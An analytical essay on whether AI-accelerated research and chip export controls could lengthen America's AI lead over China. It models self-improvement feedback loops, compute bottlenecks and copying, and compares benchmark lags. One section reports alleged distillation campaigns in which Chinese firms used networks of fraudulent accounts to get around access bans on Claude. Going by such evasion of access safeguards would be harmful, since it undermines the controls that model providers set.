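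If she is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. She reasons that progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She rounds this to 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of chips is unchanged, progress on methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up by the square of 2 to 3, or about 4 to 9 times. She raises this to around 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

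Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models, close to Cotra's figure. The fourfold gain in the March poll fits too. On her assumptions, it would make overall progress about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This agreement is reassuring but weak evidence, since it compares people's impressions with the output of a very simple model. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain in labour also requires AI to speed up at least 90% of what researchers do, which would have to include much more than writing code.

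### Is research judgement improving too?

Much of the rest is judgement, such as choosing which problem to work on, which experiment to run and which results to trust. Critics can reasonably object that judgement matters most. Anthropic replies that ideas as big as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. The company also thinks models may acquire judgement in time, as they have other abilities they once lacked.

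Anthropic's own evidence for this comes from 129 moments in real research sessions between January and March 2026 where a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

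The sample favours the models because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly. When it repeated the test on 127 moments where the human's next move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If the rates from both tests held for Mythos Preview across all research decisions, researchers would have to choose badly about two-thirds of the time before the model's choices were better more often than theirs. The rise from 51% to 64% is still informative because every model was tested on the same moments.

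In a separate experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on a whole research problem, how far a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

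*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models choose experiments, separately from how well they program. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results on eight open-ended AI research problems, while a second model, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

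This bears directly on Anthropic's argument about chips, because a model that chooses experiments twice as well gets the same result from half the computing time. But several of the other findings are less dramatic:

- The quality of the final result, ignoring the compute used, showed no acceleration. It doubled about every 14.6 months throughout.
- On four problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, which is closer to real research. This cut the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance.
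- None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a genuinely new component. The human experts produced none either, so the format may simply leave little room for invention.
- The strongest humans checked how much results varied from run to run and ignored smaller gains. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on choosing between two AI safety research proposals at a time and compared their choices with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, and it treats the researchers' preferences as correct, although nobody carried out the projects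 to see which turned out better.

On this evidence, the best models can match or beat experts at choosing the next experiment when the goal is clear, but are still worse than them at choosing the goal. Anthropic argues that progress would accelerate even if this never changed, because setting the direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5%, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 20 times. But this calculation covers only people's time, not the chips that experiments need or the time they take to run.

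### When could AI research be automated?

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecasting model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Cotra writes that her simplest extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration leads to further acceleration.

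Most of these dates come from extending trends that became steep only in late 2025, so they are not independent, and Jaffe and Sherburn call their own work a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. All the dates fall within the few years that Amodei expects chip controls to provide, but this would be much less certain if the trends slowed to their pace before 2025.

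### Do Chinese laboratories get the same help?

None of this shows that AI helps American developers more than Chinese ones, which it would have to do for the US lead to grow. No assessment like METR's appears to be public for any Chinese developer, so the evidence for comparing the two countries is indirect.

Chinese companies have capable tools of their own. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Opus 5.5 beat the expert solutions on 86 of 100 tasks, and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 also beat them on some. Jaffe and Sherburn tested GLM-5.3 and two of Moonshot's Kimi models, but left all three out of their trend because none was at the frontier when released.

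In Raschka's comparison of early December, an earlier Claude model had reached the level of the best Chinese open-weight model 93 days before. If skill at choosing experiments lags by the same amount and doubles every three months, the Chinese model would get about half as much out of each hour of computing. This estimate is rough, and the index behind the 93 days measures general ability rather than research skill.

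Chinese engineers who get around the access bans can also use American models, as they do in Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this speeds up their research.

Chips may matter more than model quality. Research agents use a lot of compute, and Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on them. A laboratory with too few chips has to choose between running agents, running the experiments they propose and serving its customers. It could have a model almost as good as Claude and still get less of a speed-up from it, but nobody has published measurements of how much less.

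## When a faster research loop widens a lead

Some arithmetic shows that a faster research loop easily widens the leader's capability gap, but lengthens its time lead only under further conditions. So some people's belief that AI which speeds up research must help whoever is ahead is about half right. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this belief as part of a "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest "could only grow over time", and ever faster, so even a small lead would become insurmountable.

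### One speed-up, three outcomes

Suppose China is six months behind and both countries make their algorithms four times as efficient each year, the rate Amodei guessed in January 2025. Six months of progress at that rate multiplies efficiency by 4^0.5 = 2, so an American company gets as much out of one chip as a Chinese company gets out of two. Now suppose AI doubles the pace of research, so that a year's work takes six months. Efficiency then grows 4 × 4 = 16-fold a year instead of fourfold. The effect on the lead depends on which country speeds up and when.

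If the speed-up comes from a country's own AI, each country speeds up when its AI reaches a certain level, and China reaches that level six months after America. During those six months, America's AI improves by a factor of 16^0.5 = 4 at the new pace, while China's improves by a factor of 2 at the old one, so the gap grows from 2 times to 4 times. Then China speeds up too, and the gap stops growing. At 16 times a year, China needs six months to make up a factor of 4, so America's lead in time is still six months.

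This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Whenever a country's pace depends only on its own level, the follower reaches each level a fixed time after the leader. If *A*(*t*) is the leader's level on date *t* and *L* is the initial time lead, the follower's level is *A*(*t* − *L*), whether progress is steady, accelerating or explosive.

Both countries might instead speed up on the same date, perhaps because Chinese engineers use the same American models as American engineers. Both sides then improve at the same rate, and the gap stays at a factor of 2. But China can now double its level in three months, since 16^0.25 = 2, so the time lead has halved.

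The time lead grows if America speeds up and China does not. If America starts with a 2-fold lead and improves 16-fold in a year while China improves 4-fold, the gap grows to 2 × 16/4 = 8-fold. At 4-fold a year, China would then need 18 months to reach the level America has already achieved, since 4^1.5 = 8. Part of this longer lead depends on the forecast that China will stay slow. If China also sped up to 16-fold a year at that point, it would need only nine months.

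For the first six months, this case is the same as the one where each side speeds up when it reaches the same level. After six months, China has AI as good as America had at the start. If that AI doubles China's pace, the time lead stays at six months; otherwise it keeps growing. So anyone who expects the time lead to keep growing has to explain why China would do research more slowly than America did with equally good AI.

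Amodei's essays don't give a reason for the lead to grow beyond six months, since the better AI he relies on reaches China too, six months later. Faster progress would still widen the capability gap between the leader and a follower six months behind, and that could matter a great deal. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that when AI progress accelerates, companies with slightly better technical skills could end up with far more power than their rivals. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled doesn't show whether the lead will grow, hold or shrink, because it covers no Chinese company.

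### A loop that feeds on itself

The research feedback loop might more than double the pace of research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express the balance between these two effects as a number, *r*, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a March 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought. The value of *r* is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips.

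Their illustration starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the whole infinite series adds up to 8 months. In general, each doubling takes

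2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last, which is less than 1 whenever *r* is above 1.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. The central estimate is 1.4 for image recognition (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was 1 to 4, but they cut this to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because the historical gains came while compute was growing fast and some of them may have depended on that growth.

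Work from 2026 has not settled whether the loop would take off. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that the loop needs two kinds of progress at once. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will hold everything up. It also has to need less compute to run, or the same chips will have to cover ever more tasks. The returns to capability and efficiency must both exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52), so either could fall short, and the loop takes off in 49% of the simulations. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of chips for training or experiments.

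Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a productivity gain that companies could measure. On their rough calibration, the acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is one point above Opus 4.7. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, so even if the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers reported was real, each point added only about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

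Even if the loop did take off, it would not lengthen the time lead by itself. In the accelerating version of the illustration, if a follower with the same number of chips starts six months after the leader, the leader has by then finished four doublings and most of a fifth, so it is more than 16 times ahead. Two months later the leader's progress mathematically becomes infinite, and the follower reaches the same point six months after that. In reality, physical limits would slow the leader down first, and the capability gap would shrink as it slowed.

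Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a less extreme version, with a probability of about 60% that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. If progress ran three times as fast as it does today, a six-month lead would equal 18 months of progress at today's pace, though the follower would still close it in six months.

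So Anthropic's argument depends less on an intelligence explosion than it may seem. If both countries go through one in turn, the US lead in time stays the same. Even without an explosion, a single doubling of pace that China could not match was enough for the 18-month lead in the earlier example.

### Why chips could make the difference

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that China might progress more slowly even with equally good AI because it has fewer chips. According to Anthropic, better methods multiply the value of compute and are discovered using compute, but cannot replace it. The multiplying effect alone would only preserve a US lead. If the US has 11 times as much compute as China and everyone's chips become twice as useful, the ratio is still 11 to 1. The lead grows only if better methods also come from compute, because then the country with more chips finds more of those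 methods.

The claim that methods can't replace compute is too strong. A Chinese company that found one of the rare tenfold improvements Amodei describes, and kept it secret, would cancel nearly all of an 11-fold disadvantage in compute. Anthropic's claim holds only if American companies soon have the same improvement, as Amodei expected with DeepSeek's innovations. So the argument assumes that ideas spread easily from China to America, while a lasting American lead requires that they don't spread easily from America to China.

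To estimate how far compute limits research, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of chips and researchers between 2014 and 2024, as chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They estimated an *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. Extra researchers can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, adding researchers without adding compute soon stops helping.

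Whitfill and Wu's answer depends on what they count. With raw compute, they estimate an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute. But researchers may need to run experiments close to the size of the best models, and those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

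The data are limited to 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate of −0.10 could be badly off if the true ratio changed over the decade. If the ratio was wrong but constant, the estimate would be little affected.

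Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to find ways around a shortage of compute. They could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and learn more from small models. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Whitfill and Wu respond that better methods make the frontier model more powerful too, so the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run stays the same.

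If experiments are the bottleneck, an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips becomes unlikely, but the country with more chips has a bigger advantage. Evidence for the bottleneck can therefore count against recursive self-improvement and for Anthropic's claim about compute. But a Chinese company with an eleventh of the chips could train models an eleventh as large and run as many experiments near that size. It would fall behind in methods only if it tried to match American models in size, or if what it learned from smaller models did not carry over to larger ones.

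Fewer chips can also slow each turn of the loop. A large training run occupies a data centre for months, and the new model can't help with research until the run ends. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay separately from the strength of the feedback. A company short of chips has to wait longer for a model of the same size or accept a smaller one.

### Methods that work best at scale

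*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that lessons from small models may not carry over to larger ones. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of those years, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Adding innovations that other researchers had measured brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

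Their proposed explanation is that the biggest innovations help larger models more. They compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the type of network it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. At 2017 compute levels, they estimate the difference was about 77 times. The switch to Transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against training data together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than it has helped smaller ones.

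Their largest models had fewer than 30 million weights, so the figures for large models are extrapolations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had also tested for gains that depend on scale and found the effect negligible. Cunningham and colleagues agree with Gundlach.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, copying American methods would not be enough for China to catch up. Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute, so improving methods beyond the level of available compute adds nothing. If both countries have methods of quality 11, but America has 11 units of compute and China has 1, America's capability is 11 × 11 = 121 and China's is 1 × 1 = 1. If methods simply multiplied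 compute at every scale, China's capability would be 11 × 1 = 11, and America's would be 11 times as high instead of 121 times.

But past innovations may have favoured large models for another reason. Compute was growing fast, so researchers looked for methods that would work better with more of it. A company with few chips has a strong incentive to look for other methods. This is the old objection that a shortage of chips drives Chinese developers to be inventive, and Gundlach's results don't refute it.

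### What an 11-fold advantage might be worth

Suppose the pace of research is proportional to compute to the power 0.3. A study Anthropic cites estimates that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if the US strengthened its restrictions. American research would then be 11^0.3 ≈ 2.05 times as fast as Chinese research, which is close to the case where only America doubles its pace. A leader that is *m* times as fast as the follower extends its time lead by 12 × (*m* − 1) months a year, or about 13 months a year here.

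Nobody has measured the exponent, so 0.3 is an assumption. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to guess it. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, 1% more of any input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models, which would leave up to two-thirds for compute. The exponent for pace should be lower than two-thirds, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If twice the effort raised the pace by only about 40%, the exponent would be roughly a third. In her estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, which implies an exponent of 0.5.

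The table shows by how many months the time lead would grow each year for different exponents if neither side's pace changed and China copied nothing.

| US compute advantage | Exponent 0.1 | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 times | 2 | 7 | 15 |
| 11 times | 3 | 13 | 28 |

The lead's growth depends heavily on both the exponent and the compute ratio. With a twofold compute advantage, the lead hardly grows whatever the exponent, and with an exponent of 0.1, even an 11-fold advantage adds only three months a year. A rule that holds for small changes in compute may also fail over a factor of 11. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could measure the effect by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. Because this would be expensive, they also propose asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the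 researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Automation probably raises the exponent, and this may be the best reason to think that self-improving AI favours America. As long as people do the research, China's large pool of talent partly makes up for its shortage of chips. Once AI does the research, more chips also mean more researchers. On Cotra's assumption of equal weights, the exponent would then rise from 0.5 towards 1, ignoring duplicated work. This change may have begun. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own AI had grown 100-fold in six months, though Cunningham and colleagues think that spending on this is still small compared with spending on salaries and experiments.

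The table overstates the long-run effect, however, because China's compute will grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both countries' compute grew at that rate, America would keep its 11-fold advantage, but China would reach America's present level in two years, since 3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 11, and would stay two years behind. Unless the loop exploded first, the time lead would approach two years, and the exponent would affect only how quickly it did so. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a similar rule of thumb, equating a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years.

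The time lead would keep growing beyond two years only if the compute ratio kept growing too. Better AI might make the ratio grow by earning its developer more money to spend on chips. Customers tend to prefer the best model available, so a company that reaches a given level six months late probably earns less from it than the first company did. But investors still pay for much of what AI companies spend, and the Chinese government could choose to fund Chinese companies in the same way.

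### How copying limits the lead

Besides doing its own research, a follower can read published papers, hire people who know the methods, or distil the leader's models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind, does its own research, and also closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month by copying the leader's advances. Because the share is fixed, the follower gains more from copying each month as the gap widens.

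Let *G* be the gap, measured in years of the follower's own research. If the leader gains *d* years on the follower each year and copying closes the gap at a yearly rate *k*, then

d*G*/d*t* = *d* − *kG*

and the gap settles at *d*/*k*. A leader that is twice as fast covers two of the follower's years in one, so *d* is 1. With a closing rate of 1, the lead settles at 12 months of the follower's own work. With a rate of 2, it settles at 6 months. A leader that began six months ahead would then stay exactly there, although it did twice as much research every year. (A closing rate of 1 does not mean that the gap disappears within a year. If the leader gained nothing new, copying at that rate would remove 63% of the gap in a year, and a rate of 2 would remove 86%.)

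These are months of work for a follower that gives up copying. One that keeps copying gets there sooner. When the gap has settled, the follower is moving as fast as the leader, which is twice the speed of its own research, so it reaches the leader's present level in 6 months or 3 months. In general the actual delay, in years, is

(1 − 1/*m*)/*k*

where *m* is again how many times as fast the leader is. However large *m* becomes, the delay cannot exceed 1/*k* years. With a closing rate of 2, even an infinitely fast leader would be only six months ahead. A faster loop would give it far better AI during those six months, but no more time.

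Copying by the follower most weakens Amodei's version of the argument, in which the leader's only advantage is better AI. Without copying, the lead in time would stay the same. If copying closed the lead at a continuous rate of 1 per year, a six-month lead would shrink to about two months within a year. The capability gap could still grow, but only if the research loop accelerated faster than the follower copied.

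It is a simplification to assume that a follower closes the gap at a constant rate. A leader may publish less as the stakes rise, and Anthropic has already withheld evidence from METR's assessment in case it helped rivals. If the best methods work well only with a lot of compute, a follower could know all of them and still be unable to use them, so having fewer chips would also slow copying. But a follower with good AI of its own might need fewer hints to work out what the leader did.

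### What a lead of 12 to 24 months requires

Anthropic's target for 2028 is a lead of 12 to 24 months. If American research is twice as fast as Chinese research, a lasting 12-month lead requires a closing rate of at most 0.5, meaning that China could close no more than 39% of the existing gap in a year by copying. For a 24-month lead, the limit is 0.25, or 22% of the gap. An 11-fold compute advantage would make American research 11 times as fast if research speed rose in proportion to compute (an exponent of 1), but this would raise the limits only to about 0.9 and 0.45. Once the leader's research is a few times as fast, slowing the copying lengthens the lead more than speeding up research further.

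The upper end of the range is also hard to sustain because, at the present growth of computing capacity, a constant 11-fold advantage gives a lead of about 24 months only if China copies nothing. Any copying would shorten that lead unless the compute ratio kept growing.

The third premise therefore holds only if American research stays faster than Chinese research at the same level of AI. On present evidence, this requires the US to have a large compute advantage that does not shrink, and the pace of research to depend heavily on compute. AI that takes over researchers' work would lengthen the lead mainly by making research depend more on compute. These conditions can hold without explosive AI progress. But if Chinese companies can copy most of a new advance within a year, they will stay less than a year behind, however fast the Americans move.

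## How large the lead is and how fast it leaks

By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese models are three to eight months behind the best American models on the market. In May, Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months". Published comparisons suggest that the lead shrank after late 2025, when it should have started to grow if AI were speeding up research only in America. A likely reason is that much of what American companies develop soon reaches their Chinese rivals.

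### Estimates of the time lead

The research organisation Epoch AI compares US and Chinese models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR also used. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed US models on this index by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April. Its method comes from school testing. CAISI gives many models the same questions and estimates the ability of each model, θ, together with the difficulty of each question, δ, on the assumption that the chance of a correct answer is

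1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

It then checks when American models reached the same ability. V4 Pro came out level with GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The two estimates differ because they use different tests. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some private ones that developers could not train for. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public coding test, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 60%. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the results. But its next estimate of the lead was lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from six months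 earlier.

Estimates diverged most after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). But The Decoder reported that it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics on which some American models score close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Kimi K3 never took full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit software flaws, while the best American models did so in 20 on average.

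The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured how far Kimi K3 lagged behind the US frontier on two indices. The lag was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index, which accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the lag was six months.

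Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence for a 6% gap in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. Such figures can't be converted into months, and they depend on how many easy tests go into the average. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both scored about 95% or higher on all but one of the school mathematics tests they were given, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%.

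### Has the lead grown?

The table shows how far leading Chinese models lagged behind American models at release, except for the last row, which gives the lag from Raschka's comparison. The figures for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are based on Epoch's scores and the release dates of American models with similar scores.

| Chinese model | Basis of estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Epoch AI's index | 1–4 |
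| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | Epoch AI's index | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch AI's index | 4–5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | Raschka | about 3 |

On Epoch's index, the lead grew during 2025 and shrank in the first half of 2026. Individual scores are uncertain by around three points. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points equal about two and a half months of progress. But the narrowing in 2026 also appears in other data. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyberattack tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. However, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*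 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the overall lag of open-weight models had risen slightly, from three months to four.

Estimates like these would be slow to show a growing lead, because they measure how long ago American models were at China's current level. Suppose China was eight months behind in October 2025, and America alone then doubled its pace. For the next eight months, Chinese models would reach levels that American models had passed before the speed-up, so the measured lag would stay at eight months. A steady measured lag through mid-2026 would therefore not rule out a growing lead.

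On Epoch's index, the lag fell because Chinese developers took seven and a half months, from December to July, to make progress that had taken American developers ten or eleven. So Chinese developers sped up too, or at least their benchmark scores rose faster. scaling01 suggests that catching up is easier than leading because the leader shows which directions work, that Chinese companies may train for the best-known benchmarks, and that they distil American models. AI could also be helping them with their own research.

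The capability gap may have grown even if the lag in months has shrunk. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that the best models can complete. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. With an 8-month lag and an 8-month doubling time, the leader can complete tasks twice as long as the follower can. With a 5.5-month lag and a 4.7-month doubling time, it can complete tasks 2^(5.5/4.7) ≈ 2.3 times as long.

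### Models the public cannot use

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they understate the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. The company gave it to selected partners in April, and in early June it released Fable 5, which scores about the same on Epoch's index. So Anthropic could use a model of roughly this quality in its own research about three and a half months before the public could.

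scaling01 also estimated when Chinese models would catch up with Mythos Preview. Extending the Chinese trend on Epoch's index gave March 2027, which is 11 months after the model's announcement and just over 12 months after Anthropic's staff got it. By that count, the lead already reaches the bottom of Anthropic's 12-to-24-month target. However, the date comes from a fitted line with a range of several months, and the staff may have started with an earlier version of the model.

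Chinese companies have unreleased models too, and nobody has published a comparison of the two countries' internal models. scaling01 expects American companies to hold models back longer, partly because they test them more thoroughly for safety and partly because of legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous cyber and biological abilities.

### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts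 at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

According to Anthropic, the companies collected Claude's answers, mostly on coding and the use of software tools, for their own models to imitate. DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers against a set of criteria. Developers can use such grades for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software cannot check. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

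Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation that month, telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits. According to Anthropic's May paper, a Chinese state-owned outlet called distillation the "back door" that the country's AI companies depend on. Fortune (2026) questioned where illicit copying ends and standard industry practice begins.

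It is much less clear how much of China's progress distillation explains. Anthropic says Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part", but has not published an estimate of how much worse the Chinese models would be without it. The company also has a stake in the answer. As Anthropic itself argues, if Chinese developers are keeping up through their own inventions, chip controls are not working very well, but if they are keeping up by copying, the controls may be working and need only an accompanying ban on copying. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges, yet in April it had the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. Either a small number of well-chosen exchanges is worth a lot, DeepSeek copied mainly from other companies, or distillation contributed little to that model.

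scaling01 thinks distillation accounts for some of China's progress but says its extent is unknown. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the American frontier in post-training than in pretraining. That is what one would expect if Moonshot had learned from Claude's answers, since they can teach a model how to carry out a task but cannot replace a larger first stage of training. Kimi K3 is also strong at the agent and coding tasks that Moonshot allegedly targeted and weak at exploiting software, a weakness that The Decoder suggests distillation may explain. But coding is also what customers pay for, so Moonshot had every reason to concentrate on it anyway.

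The most direct evidence that distillation matters came in November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.ai had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, which an unnamed source blamed partly on better American safeguards against distillation. If Z.ai had gained little from access to American models, losing that access should not have delayed it. Still, this is one person's account of one model. That same week, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models about three or four times its size because of a new design.

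### Other ways the lead leaks

Publishing a model's weights gives away the whole model. So far, American companies have given away little that China lacked. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored about 140 on Epoch's index, below the 145 of an open-weight model Alibaba had released in July. OpenAI also released GPT-5 that August, which scored 150, but kept its weights private.

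Stealing a closed model's weights would be far more damaging than distilling it, because the thief would skip months of research and training at once, whereas distillation copies abilities piece by piece and imperfectly. The thief would still need enough chips to run the model, and would not necessarily learn how to build the next one. Weights are easy to carry. According to a rumour repeated by scaling01, Mythos has 10 trillion of them, which would fit on a single large hard drive at one byte each. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he did not want China to get a very powerful model through either theft or release.

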